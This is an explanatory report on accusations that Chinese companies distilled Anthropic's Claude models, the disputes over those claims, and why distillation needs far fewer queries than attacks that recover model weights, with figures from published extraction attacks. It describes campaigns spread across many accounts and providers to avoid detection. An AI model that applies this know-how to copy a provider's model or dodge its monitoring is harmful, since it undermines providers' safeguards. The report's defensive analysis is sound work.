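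In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies name six companies, which they say spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that none of these could detect a campaign alone. They recommend that all three groups compare their records, and that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, and can require users to prove their identity. It doesn't mention proof of work among its defences.

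### How far the accusations are settled

The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

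The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it and had switched between several methods of access to avoid detection (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence, some of whom credited the model's technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's annotated translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

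The September advisory repeats the claim about Fable, but in the ten-day episode in the table, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to Opus, a different Anthropic model. The advisory also says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Beijing rejected the advisory too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

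These disputes matter for deciding who did what and how much Kimi K3 derives from Claude, but they matter less for query limits. Whichever company was behind the accounts, tens of thousands of them can send millions of queries while each stays within an ordinary customer's allowance.

### Copying behaviour without the weights

None of these accusations involves stolen weights. Attacks that recover weights need precise measurements, because they work out each unit from a change of slope or a fold in the decision boundary. Distillation needs only examples of good answers, and small errors tend to cancel out over many examples.

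If the provider of the classifier for cats, dogs, foxes and wolves returned a random label for the 5% of photographs closest to the decision boundary, an attacker looking for folds there would find only noise. But someone who submitted 10,000 ordinary photographs would still receive at least 9,500 correct labels, which would be good training data for a copy.

Dziedzic and colleagues list how many queries published attacks of this kind make. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs.

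| What the attacker can send | Answers the attacks use | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs like those in the training data | Labels | Under 10,000 |
| Other real photographs | Labels or logits | 1,000 to 50,000 |
| Synthetic images only | Logits | 20 million |

By comparison, Ito, Miura and Todo needed 5.3 billion label-only queries to recover the weights of a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. Even if someone proved that no attack could recover the weights with fewer queries, an attacker held below that number could still carry out many thousands of successful distillations.

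The gap is just as clear for language models. The attack on the last layer needs scores for individual tokens, so it can't start if an API returns only text, whereas distillation can use text alone. Random sampling of words makes no difference to distillation, since any good answer can serve as a training example. The student model can also have a different width, a different number of layers and far fewer weights than the original. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected.

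### What a bound on weight recovery would protect

A thief with the weights can run the original model at once, while a distiller still has to train one, which Anthropic notes takes advanced chips at this scale. The distiller's model may also be worse than the original, particularly on tasks that the collected answers don't cover. That gap may be smaller than it seems, because Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about those subjects.

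The exact weights are also more useful than a distilled copy for attacking the original model. For example, a message that gets past a distilled copy of a spam filter won't necessarily get past the original.

A bound would also protect secrets that the weights contain but ordinary answers don't reveal, such as the key in a network built to decrypt its input. Another example is the signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, which depends on the last layer's weights. A distilled model has its own last layer, so its log probabilities would fail the signature test even if its text were as good as the original's.
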